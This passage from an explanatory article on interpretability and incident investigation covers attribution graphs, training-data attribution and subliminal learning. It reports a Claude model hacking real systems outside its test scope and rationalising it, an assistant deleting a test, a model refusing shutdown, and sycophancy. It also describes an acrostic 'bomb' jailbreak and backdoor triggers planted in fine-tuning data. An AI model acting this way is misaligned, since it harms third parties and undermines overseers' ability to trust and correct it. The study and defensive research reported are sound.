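Lindsey and colleagues also studied a jailbreak that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words. Claude 3.5 Haiku spelled out the word, began to give instructions and then broke off to refuse. According to the graph, the model had assembled the word letter by letter without forming the idea of a bomb. Activating a "make a bomb" feature at that point could make it refuse immediately. The graph also suggested that starting a new sentence gave the model a chance to refuse. The researchers tested this simply by changing the prompt to tell the model not to use punctuation, and the jailbreak became somewhat more effective.

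### What the graphs leave out

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that the replacement is imperfect. Without the error terms, the largest replacement for a small 18-layer model matched the original's next-token prediction on only 50% of test prompts. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Error terms make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a garbled request to write malware, nearly everything active on the garbled words was an error term, so they could not trace the refusal to its source.

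The graphs also don't show why the model attends to particular earlier words. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to this prediction, but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came right after "Aunt". In another example, the model was asked a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but left out how the model worked out that B was right. This could be a serious gap for agents, if their next action depends on which part of a long history they draw on.

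A graph normally includes only active features. If the coding assistant deleted the refund test because nothing prompted it to consult the programmer, the graph would not show the missing consideration. Comparing two prompts can help, as when the researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing the Batkin and Jordan prompts.

The replacement model may also reach the right output by a different route from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph can suggest experiments but not replace them. When they made the same change to both models, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer.

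Other researchers can now check such results on open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) presents free software for building graphs and intervening on features, tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

Long agent transcripts remain hard to explain because each graph covers the choice of a single token. A delete command contains several tokens, and the decision behind it may have formed thousands of tokens earlier. Following a few chosen directions through a transcript takes much less work. Anthropic did this in a long coding session, where the "desperate" pattern became active as Claude identified how much of its token budget it had used. The Gemma study's probe could predict blackmail by the end of the model's reasoning, but not when the model first identified its leverage. This approach can show when a known signal appears, but it misses any signal for which no direction has been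 chosen.

### When an explanation matches the network

"Dallas, then Texas, then Austin" describes a small algorithm. Causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed since 2021, defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists causal abstraction among the main approaches to intervening on models.

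The investigator writes the explanation as a small causal model and assigns each of its intermediate variables to part of the network's activations. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the explanation is that it adds the first two and then the third. For the inputs 1 + 2 + 3 and 4 + 5 + 6, the subtotals are 1 + 2 = 3 and 4 + 5 = 9. Replacing the first subtotal with the second in the causal model changes the first answer from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. The investigator then copies the activations that supposedly hold the subtotal from the network's second run into its first. If the network also answers 12, the explanation passes this test.

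The explanation is an exact abstraction if such swaps give matching answers for every variable and every pair of inputs. For real networks, researchers usually report the share of tested swaps that match. Replacing Texas with California was a successful test of this kind, but it covered only one pair of inputs.

A swap that copies only one direction within an activation can also succeed for the wrong reason, an illusion that Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues demonstrated in 2023. In a toy case, an activation consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*. The value of *x* is 1 when the assistant reads about an obsolete test and 0 when it reads about a current one, but no later layer uses *x*. A high *y* would lead to a deletion, but *y* is 0 in both cases. So the activation is (1, 0) for the obsolete test and (0, 0) for the current one.

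Suppose an investigator copies only the part that lies along the diagonal, where *x* and *y* are equal. This changes the current test's activation from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the increase in *y* may cause the assistant to delete the test. The diagonal then appears to carry the information "obsolete" and to cause the deletion, although the model never normally uses it that way. Copying the whole activation, (1, 0), would have changed nothing, and comparing the two results would have exposed the illusion.

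Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it would also rule out some explanations that both sides consider good. They thought the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their method.

Even a genuine match may not be the only one. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass the causal tests for the same network. For instance, "exactly one of A and B is true" can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both algorithms give the same outputs, and both may pass the causal tests.

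Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if people only need explanations to predict and control a model. That seems right for the two ways of computing the logical function, but the difference would matter if "the test is an obstacle" and "the test is obsolete" both fitted the assistant's activations. The investigator would then have to decide between them with a rerun, such as the one with a note that the test is current.

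### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability attempts to reverse-engineer networks into components and explain how those components work together. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that it rests on a mistaken assumption. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracing individual molecules. In a complex system, countless weak interactions produce the behaviour, and there may be no underlying process that a person could follow.

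They also argue that an explanation short enough for people to use has to leave out unusual cases, which is often where the dangers lie. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a usable explanation might be a paragraph long. If so little text could capture the model's behaviour, the model could probably have been far smaller.

Their third argument is based on the field's record. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months tracing one behaviour in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the components they found performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In 2025, Google DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, by finding and adjusting patterns spread across many neurons.

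The compression argument is much weaker against an explanation of one contrast, such as the account of the Karpathy error. The same is true of the objection that a network may have no short and true explanation. The point about unusual cases still applies, because the same circuit may not explain the next fact the model invents.

The steering results partly support both sides. The work on emotion patterns is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, because the researchers changed broad patterns without first working out a circuit. But Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona with a sparse autoencoder, and they report that the autoencoder helped them make progress faster than simpler ways of finding directions. Their report is hard to reconcile with the claim in AI Frontiers that the returns have been roughly nonexistent.

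Defenders of circuit research also appeal to complex systems. In a joint review published by Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath compare models to living organisms, whose mechanisms nobody designed. They conclude that understanding models will be more like natural science than engineering. Biologists study both molecules and whole animals, so researchers cannot decide which level to work on from the comparison alone.

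Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has since come to agree with the critics in part. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how the team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering models and now chooses work it can test on current ones. One of Nanda's examples is Anthropic's research on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises when it is being tested, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.

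*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's longer statement, recommends judging progress by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for a real safety goal. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and developing new ones only when these fail. Predicting how an edited prompt will change a model's behaviour is one such proxy task, and Karvonen and colleagues found that tools for reading activations did not help with it.

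A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how people will use them, citing Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted the effects of their theories before developing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that because interpretability takes more resources than methods that only use a model's inputs and outputs, requiring all research to beat those methods on a measurable task will favour whatever improves the score, whether or not it leads to understanding.

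The objections concern what the field should study over many years. The pragmatic order makes sense for someone investigating a single incident, because reading the reasoning, editing the prompt and steering take much less work than building a transcoder. A graph becomes worth the effort when those methods can't rule out either of two explanations and the choice between them depends on a few identifiable tokens.

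## Tracing a behaviour to training or configuration

Even a complete attribution graph of the refund incident would describe weights that training had already set, and many different training histories could have produced the same circuit. To stop the next model from deleting tests, the developer needs to know which data or reward to change.

A behaviour may also come from outside the weights. Most chatbots have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before each conversation. Other code selects which posts, files or memories to add to the model's input. This configuration can change overnight without any training.

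### Grok's instructions

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced the posts to a software update from the night before, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update had unintentionally added outdated instructions to Grok's existing ones and stayed live for 16 hours.

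The software developer Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation of how it found the cause. The company ran "multiple ablations and experiments" (an ablation removes one part to see what changes) and blamed three lines of instructions. They told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. These tests were counterfactual reruns, but xAI did not report how often the behaviour occurred in each one, so outsiders cannot tell whether one line was enough or all three were needed.

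Another possible cause was a change to Grok's public instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The new instruction closely resembles one of the lines xAI blamed but is not among them. If the two instructions had overlapping effects, removing only one could give a misleading result.

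xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", as Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler* reports. Yet on 12 July Musk complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" after spending hours on the system prompt, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Both statements can be true, because they fit different contrasts. The update may explain why Grok praised Hitler on 8 July rather than a few days earlier. It does much less to explain why an instruction to be blunt and engaging led to praise of Hitler rather than to ordinary rudeness. Training may explain that, since xAI trained Grok partly on X posts. Giving the same three lines to another company's model would be a simple test.

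On the evening of 8 July, Grok itself attributed the posts to "an earlier model iteration", which does not match what xAI later found. A model has no access to the history of the software around it unless someone puts that history in the prompt.

### Retraining without the suspected cause

A developer who suspects a dataset or a reward can train the model again without it, much as they would delete a suspect line from a prompt. This is the cleanest test because the developer can keep everything else the same and doesn't need a theory of how the network works. It is also the most expensive, and one retrained model is not enough, because training also involves chance. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a small model three times with identical settings to answer one nonsense word with another. The finished models did so on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. If a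 developer removed a suspected cause, retrained once and saw a fall from 100% to 40%, chance alone could explain it.

Developers can save money by first finding the stage of training at which the behaviour appeared. They can test copies of the model saved along the way, although a rare behaviour may not show up in thousands of runs. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to exaggerate whatever a stage of training changed. For every possible next token, the software computes

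amplified score = score after + α (score after − score before)

and samples from the amplified scores. Goodfire fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, 5% of it bad. The model gave harmful replies to an unrelated question about a husband in about 1 in 10,000 runs, and amplification raised this to 1 in 30. The method overstates how common a behaviour is and does not identify the data responsible, but it can show which stage to investigate.

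In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched the training data for the source of an unwanted behaviour and went on to retraining. They studied Tülu 3, an open model with published training data, which sometimes answered with computer code when a question merely used formal language. To find out why, they had another model list features of every training example. They then found the 1,000 response features most similar to the unwanted behaviour and counted which features recurred in the corresponding prompts. Elaborate vocabulary accounted for 831 of the 1,000. The word "elucidate", for example, appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses came from a single coding dataset.

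Tülu 3 also denied some true facts, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers suspected that the cause was a group of about 250 training examples that correct false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. They trained new models with different numbers of these examples, and the models trained on fewer of them denied fewer true facts. Adding examples that accepted true claims also reduced these denials, and in every case the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. The 250 examples came from a set of about 11,000 that taught the model to challenge users, and removing the whole set also lowered the general rate of denials.

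This is strong evidence about fine-tuning on examples, but the retrained models did not go through full reinforcement learning, which can strengthen or weaken what a model learned earlier.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI checked ChatGPT for verbal tics because users had complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its replies and asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The timing suggested that something about the new model was responsible, but the new model differed from the old one in many ways, and the timing didn't show which difference mattered.

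The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in responses using ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which came with a system prompt asking for playful language. These made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. This was still only a correlation, since users who chose the personality might, for instance, have asked more often about fantasy games.

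OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for encouraging the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the outputs answered the same tasks, a difference in topic cannot explain the difference in scores. But the outputs with creatures may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI does not mention replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the same text again, which would show whether the word itself raised the score.

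The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared in responses without the prompt. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It took this as a sign that the habit had spread from responses with the prompt to those without it. That is plausible, but both rates would also have risen together if a different reward or dataset had encouraged goblins everywhere. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would distinguish the two explanations.

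OpenAI also described a feedback loop. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, so a tic that was rewarded in training can appear in those examples and be imitated. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 could therefore have learned the habit from this data, but the search does not establish how much the data contributed.

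Only one removal has a reported result. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This tested whether the prompt triggered the mentions, but not the effect of the reward, which had already shaped the weights.

OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out examples with creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 had. The habit therefore didn't require the Nerdy prompt and must have been in the weights. For Codex, OpenAI used an instruction instead. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction, which appeared twice in the prompt, told GPT-5.5 not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

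The reward is probably the main cause of the habit, because it favoured outputs with creatures and applied only to the Nerdy replies, where goblins clustered. But OpenAI does not report how often goblins appear in the replies of a model trained without the reward. It also changed the reward and the data together, so even a later model without goblins would not show how much each had contributed.

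### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI removed the cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy within days but could not say exactly what it was. An update completed on 25 April 2025 had made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, and the more balanced behaviour returned, which is good evidence that something in the update was responsible.

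OpenAI's explanation changed as it investigated. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably made the problem worse by favouring agreeable replies.

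Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but those tests would have missed sycophancy that appeared only when two changes were combined. The rollback undid all the changes together, so it could not show which ones were responsible either.

OpenAI reduced much of the harm by editing the system prompt the night before the rollback began, even though the cause lay in training. A successful change to the prompt is therefore poor evidence that the prompt caused the problem. The Grok case differs because xAI could undo a recent change to the instructions and easily test individual lines.

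### Estimating the effect of a training example

Retraining can test a suspected cause, but a developer may not have one to test. Anthropic, for example, searched for a root cause of Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's test and did not find one. Training-data attribution tries to identify possible causes by scoring every training example for its contribution to a particular output. Measuring these contributions directly would require a separate training run with each example removed, so researchers estimate them instead.

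The classic estimate is the influence function, which comes from statistics and which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. Let *L*(z, θ) be the loss, which measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts an example *z*. Training on *N* examples aims for the parameters θ* with the lowest average loss. Adding an example with a small weight ε changes the goal to minimising

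(1/N) Σ_i L(z_i, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

and the best parameters then move by approximately

Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The gradient ∇*L* lists, for each parameter, how much a slight increase would change the loss on the new example. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ*. Where it curves sharply, the existing examples constrain the parameters more tightly, so a new example moves them less. This is why the formula uses the inverse of *H*.

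If *f* measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of the delete command, the influence of the example on it is

influence = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

A positive value means adding the example should make the deletion more likely. Setting ε to 1/N corresponds to adding one copy of the example, and −1/N to removing one.

For example, suppose a model with one parameter predicts the number of sentences in a reply. Its loss is half the squared error, and its ten training examples average 5 sentences, so the best value of the parameter is 5. For a new example with 16 sentences, the gradient is 5 − 16 = −11, and *H* is 1. The formula gives a change of 11/10, for an estimated prediction of 6.1. Retraining on all eleven examples gives 66/11 = 6. The estimate is slightly too high because the formula treats a curved relationship as a straight line.

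For a language model, *H* has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is too large to invert directly. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent, among other simplifications. This let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with the previous record of 300 million.

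One output they traced was an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal wants its crew to stay, followed by a story about a man close to death in a desert. The researchers concluded that such role-playing comes from imitating similar behaviour in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning. They also found that, for most behaviours, influence was spread over many texts rather than concentrated in one.

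The analysis had large gaps. The assistant was a fine-tuned model, but the researchers computed influences only for pretraining. They used only the parameters in the MLP layers and searched only part of the training data.

More fundamentally, the formula assumes that training reached a unique lowest point of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. In practice, the method estimates what would happen if someone nudged the finished model towards an example while keeping its other outputs and its parameters close to their original values. Grosse and colleagues expected this estimate to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

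### Testing the scores

Researchers can check attribution scores against retraining on a small scale. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) does this with the linear datamodeling score, using 100 models, each trained on a different random half of the data. Adding up the attribution scores of the examples in each half gives a prediction of how well that model will do on a given text. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual results.

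Training on random halves of the data is a weak test for redundant causes. If any one of 250 examples is enough to teach a behaviour, practically every half will contain some of them, so the behaviour will persist. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges that influence functions may miss such groups. The researchers trained 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed, which would not have been feasible at a larger scale.

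In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influential examples contain what the model needed to learn. They chose facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and points of grammar, such as "The boy hurt himself" rather than "herself". For each one, they trained one model on all the data and another without the relevant sentences. They kept the test cases that only the model with the full data got right, and checked whether three versions of influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

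On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but many did not contain the fact or the construction itself. The scores may still be right, because in earlier experiments models learned unusual phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from related constructions after researchers had removed every direct example. An investigator may therefore read correctly ranked examples without recognising the cause.

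Newer methods compare activations instead of changes to billions of parameters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, introduced representation gradient tracing, or RepT. For every example, it takes the activation *h* at the last token of the prompt and the gradient *g* at the first token of the response, which describes how the activation there would have to change to make the response more likely. It joins the two into one list and scores a training example by

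score = cos([h_train, g_train], [h_test, g_test])

The researchers planted harmful answers, a hidden trigger and false facts in fine-tuning data, then checked how many of the 100 top-ranked examples were planted ones. For Llama-2-7B, the results were:

| Planted data | Share of all examples | RepT | Best older method | Classic influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 99.6% | 42.5% | 5.6% |
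| Trigger "TY" | 5% | 99.9% | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Silver's symbol changed to that of sodium | 10% | 93.9% | 39.1% | 34.7% |

RepT is clearly better at this task and uses far less computation. But the planted examples resembled the test prompts, and RepT measures resemblance, so it would rank an example with the trigger highly even if the model had already learned the behaviour from the others. The results show that RepT can find a concentrated set of bad examples, but not that it can find a cause that does not resemble its effect.

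Tracing a behaviour to reinforcement learning is harder still, because the same text can strengthen or weaken the behaviour depending on its score. Nautiyal's experiment resembles the goblin case. After a short round of fine-tuning on examples, the model received a bonus for answering "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", but only in some of its early attempts. In a closely matched earlier version, retraining without the attempts that had earned the bonus lowered the rate of the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of other attempts had no effect, so the attempts that had earned the bonus were known to be the cause.

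Several attribution methods identified when the model was learning, but not which attempts had taught it the word. In one of the three runs, about 40% of the attempts they ranked highest had the bonus, compared with 9% by chance. But ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, without any reference to the behaviour, did just as well. The training algorithm learns from differences in score between attempts at the same prompt, and the bonus created such differences, so the steps with bonuses had larger gradients. Among the steps where the model was learning anything, every method was close to chance.

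Attribution scores can still suggest experiments. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces how individual training examples affect a model's features. One example that taught a model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog also seemed to push it towards refusing requests to describe religious and ethnic groups. The paper presents such results as hypotheses to test by retraining.

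### When the data look harmless

OpenAI could search its training data for goblins because the habit involved a word that also appeared in the data. But in 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass through data with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model in its prompt that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the prompt about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

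A person who read all the number lists would find nothing about cats. A teacher told to love cats picks slightly different digits, and these small statistical differences pass the trait to the student. Earlier work found that the effect disappears if the student does not train on the tokens where its predictions differ from the teacher's.

Ordinary sentences can also pass a trait from a teacher model to a student model. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students were trained on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher with a favourite animal. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was on unrelated subjects, and by 18.1 points when its content contradicted the preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight of its new tasks and presented a method for detecting and preventing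 it.

Rewards can also carry a hidden trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model trained only on its own outputs, which a judge with a hidden preference had scored. The student picked up the preference, and the transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference in rewards between judges. An investigator in such a case would have to examine the scores, since the student wrote all the text.

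It is uncertain how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The effect was weak when the addition was very small or very large, and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of replies with the system prompt used in its training, and in 12.9% without one. The rate before training was 8.9%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites other work that found the effect brittle. However, Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public.

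Transfer also seems to require that the teacher and student come from the same model, though the evidence for exceptions is mixed. Developers often meet this condition when they train a model on outputs from its predecessor or from an earlier version of itself. Removing every example that mentions a goblin may therefore still leave examples that teach the habit. With a record of which model wrote each example, investigators could identify a possible source that they couldn't find from the text alone. They could then test it by retraining on the same tasks with answers from a model that lacks the trait.

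## An incident examined with every method: Claude Mythos 5 in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was working in a simulation. Anthropic accepted these statements as sincere at the time. It said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise, and it described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

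In September Anthropic published a longer investigation and withdrew that explanation. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player tries to retrieve hidden data from a practice network. According to the prompt, Mythos 5 had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left a connection open. Over nearly 1,900 actions, the model published harmful software that outside computers installed, and it entered a real company's database. It was preparing to continue when the session timed out.

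If Mythos 5 had simply been mistaken about where it was, signs of the real internet should have corrected that belief and led it to stop. Anthropic's revised explanation is that the model showed biased reasoning, reading the evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. To choose between the explanations, the investigators read the model's reasoning, questioned the model, reran edited transcripts, examined its activations and searched its training data. Outside researchers could not have done all of this, because Anthropic does not release the model's weights or training data.

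### The same evidence in and out of context

Mythos 5 had good reason to expect a simulation at first, since the prompt ruled out internet access and the practice network really was artificial. It is harder to explain why the model kept believing this despite later evidence. It noticed that a public website's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In its next reasoning step, it wrote that carrying out its plan on the real site would not be okay, then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When outside security systems later examined its software, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

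The investigators found only three places, about 1% of all actions, where the reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet. For 72% of actions it described the results as part of the simulation, and for the other 27% it did not address whether they were real or simulated. The investigators then showed each result by itself to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as real.

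Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but the gap between 1% and 79% overstates the bias. The fresh copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. Unlike the copies, the original had also read a prompt stating that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to expect a simulation.

The realistic results should eventually have outweighed that reason, though. Suppose the prompt made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each realistic result was twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. If the results were independent, seven of them would multiply the odds by 2⁷ = 128, enough to make the real internet the more likely explanation. Mythos 5 received hundreds of them. The results were not really independent, because one very faithful replica of the internet could have produced them all. But a replica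 on that scale would be surprising in a practice exercise, and the model never tested systematically for one. Anthropic calls the model's assessment negligent as well as biased.

### Answers that depended on the question

The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. That share fell to about 60% a hundred actions later, about 15% by action 250, and close to zero by the time the model carried out the plan, around action 1,400.

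This pattern does not fit an honest mistake well, because the model was most willing to admit possible harm when it made its decision, and became less willing as evidence accumulated that the situation was real. Anthropic takes the early answers to suggest that the model knowingly took actions that might be harmful. The answers do not quite show this, because the model may not have considered the harm until someone asked, as in AISI's comparison of answers with behaviour.

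The answers also changed after the software replaced the long transcript with a summary for the second time. The share acknowledging real effects jumped from near zero to about 40%. The facts were the same, so the form in which the model received its own history must have affected its answers.

When the investigators described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with humans, but does not consider the effect large. However, a promise of privacy also implies that there is something to confess. Asking the same private question in a test that really is simulated would show how often that implication alone produces an admission. The investigators also found that the share acknowledging harm was 13% just after dangerous actions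 and 17% just after non-dangerous ones, which is at most weak evidence of rationalisation.

Some of the answers contradicted each other. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. The investigators pointed out that it had promised not to take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. It called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%. When the model admitted some risk and was then challenged in this way, it went back to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. The challenge contained no new evidence about the target, so the lower estimate looks like a way to resolve the conflict without giving up the plan.

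### Changing the evidence

The investigators reran Mythos 5 from two points, one where it was still exploring and had done nothing harmful, and one where it was about to commit to its plan. They edited the preceding results to look more like the real internet or more like a simulation, then let the model continue for five turns.

At the second point, signs of reality increased how often the model said the target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%, but it acted outside the practice network in about 45% of runs either way. At the earlier point, it did so in 74% to 89% of runs, and editing the evidence had no clear effect. In one rerun, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real service or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

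This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation, because the edits changed what the model wrote about its situation but its behaviour stayed much the same. A smaller follow-up is less convincing because the margins of error overlap. After the reruns, the investigators asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems, and it said they might in 10% of unedited runs and 17% of runs with signs that the situation was real.

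Mythos 5's beliefs about whether the target was real did affect its behaviour when the evidence was explicit. When one added line stated that the target was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never carried out its plan by the original route. In 22% of these runs, it looked for a simulated place to do the same thing. A model indifferent to real harm would have had no reason to look for one. Both results make sense if Mythos 5 went ahead unless it had proof that the target was real. It should have gone ahead only with good evidence that the target was simulated.

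AISI's experiment seems to conflict with this, because Mythos 5 continued that attack despite being told outright that the maintainer was real. The position of the statement may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the most recent result, before the model had committed to a course of action. AISI put its clarifications in a summary of earlier work, at a point when the model was about to submit malicious code.

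Anthropic's next experiment supports this explanation. The investigators inserted a reminder into the transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the model must not touch any others. When the reminder came last in the transcript, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns. This fell to 55% when one turn of the model's activity followed the reminder, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped.

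Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth. The experiment may exaggerate the effect somewhat. If the turns after the reminder came from the original run, which had no reminder, the edited transcript showed a model that had already ignored an instruction. A model continuing that transcript might keep ignoring the instruction because doing so fits the earlier text. The investigators could test this by inserting the reminder and keeping only runs in which the model itself continued the behaviour after the reminder.

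Reruns of another incident led to a different diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's. It wrote openly that the company was real, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part.

| Change to Opus 4.7's transcript | Runs that accessed the real company's systems |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
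| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

After the company's notice, most of the remaining activity was reading pages without changing anything. So the belief that mattered for Opus 4.7 was about permission. The experiment also shows that a moderately strong edit to a transcript can change a model's behaviour in this kind of test. This makes it less likely that Mythos 5 did not respond to signs that the situation was real only because edited transcripts have little effect.

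### Signs of unspoken doubt

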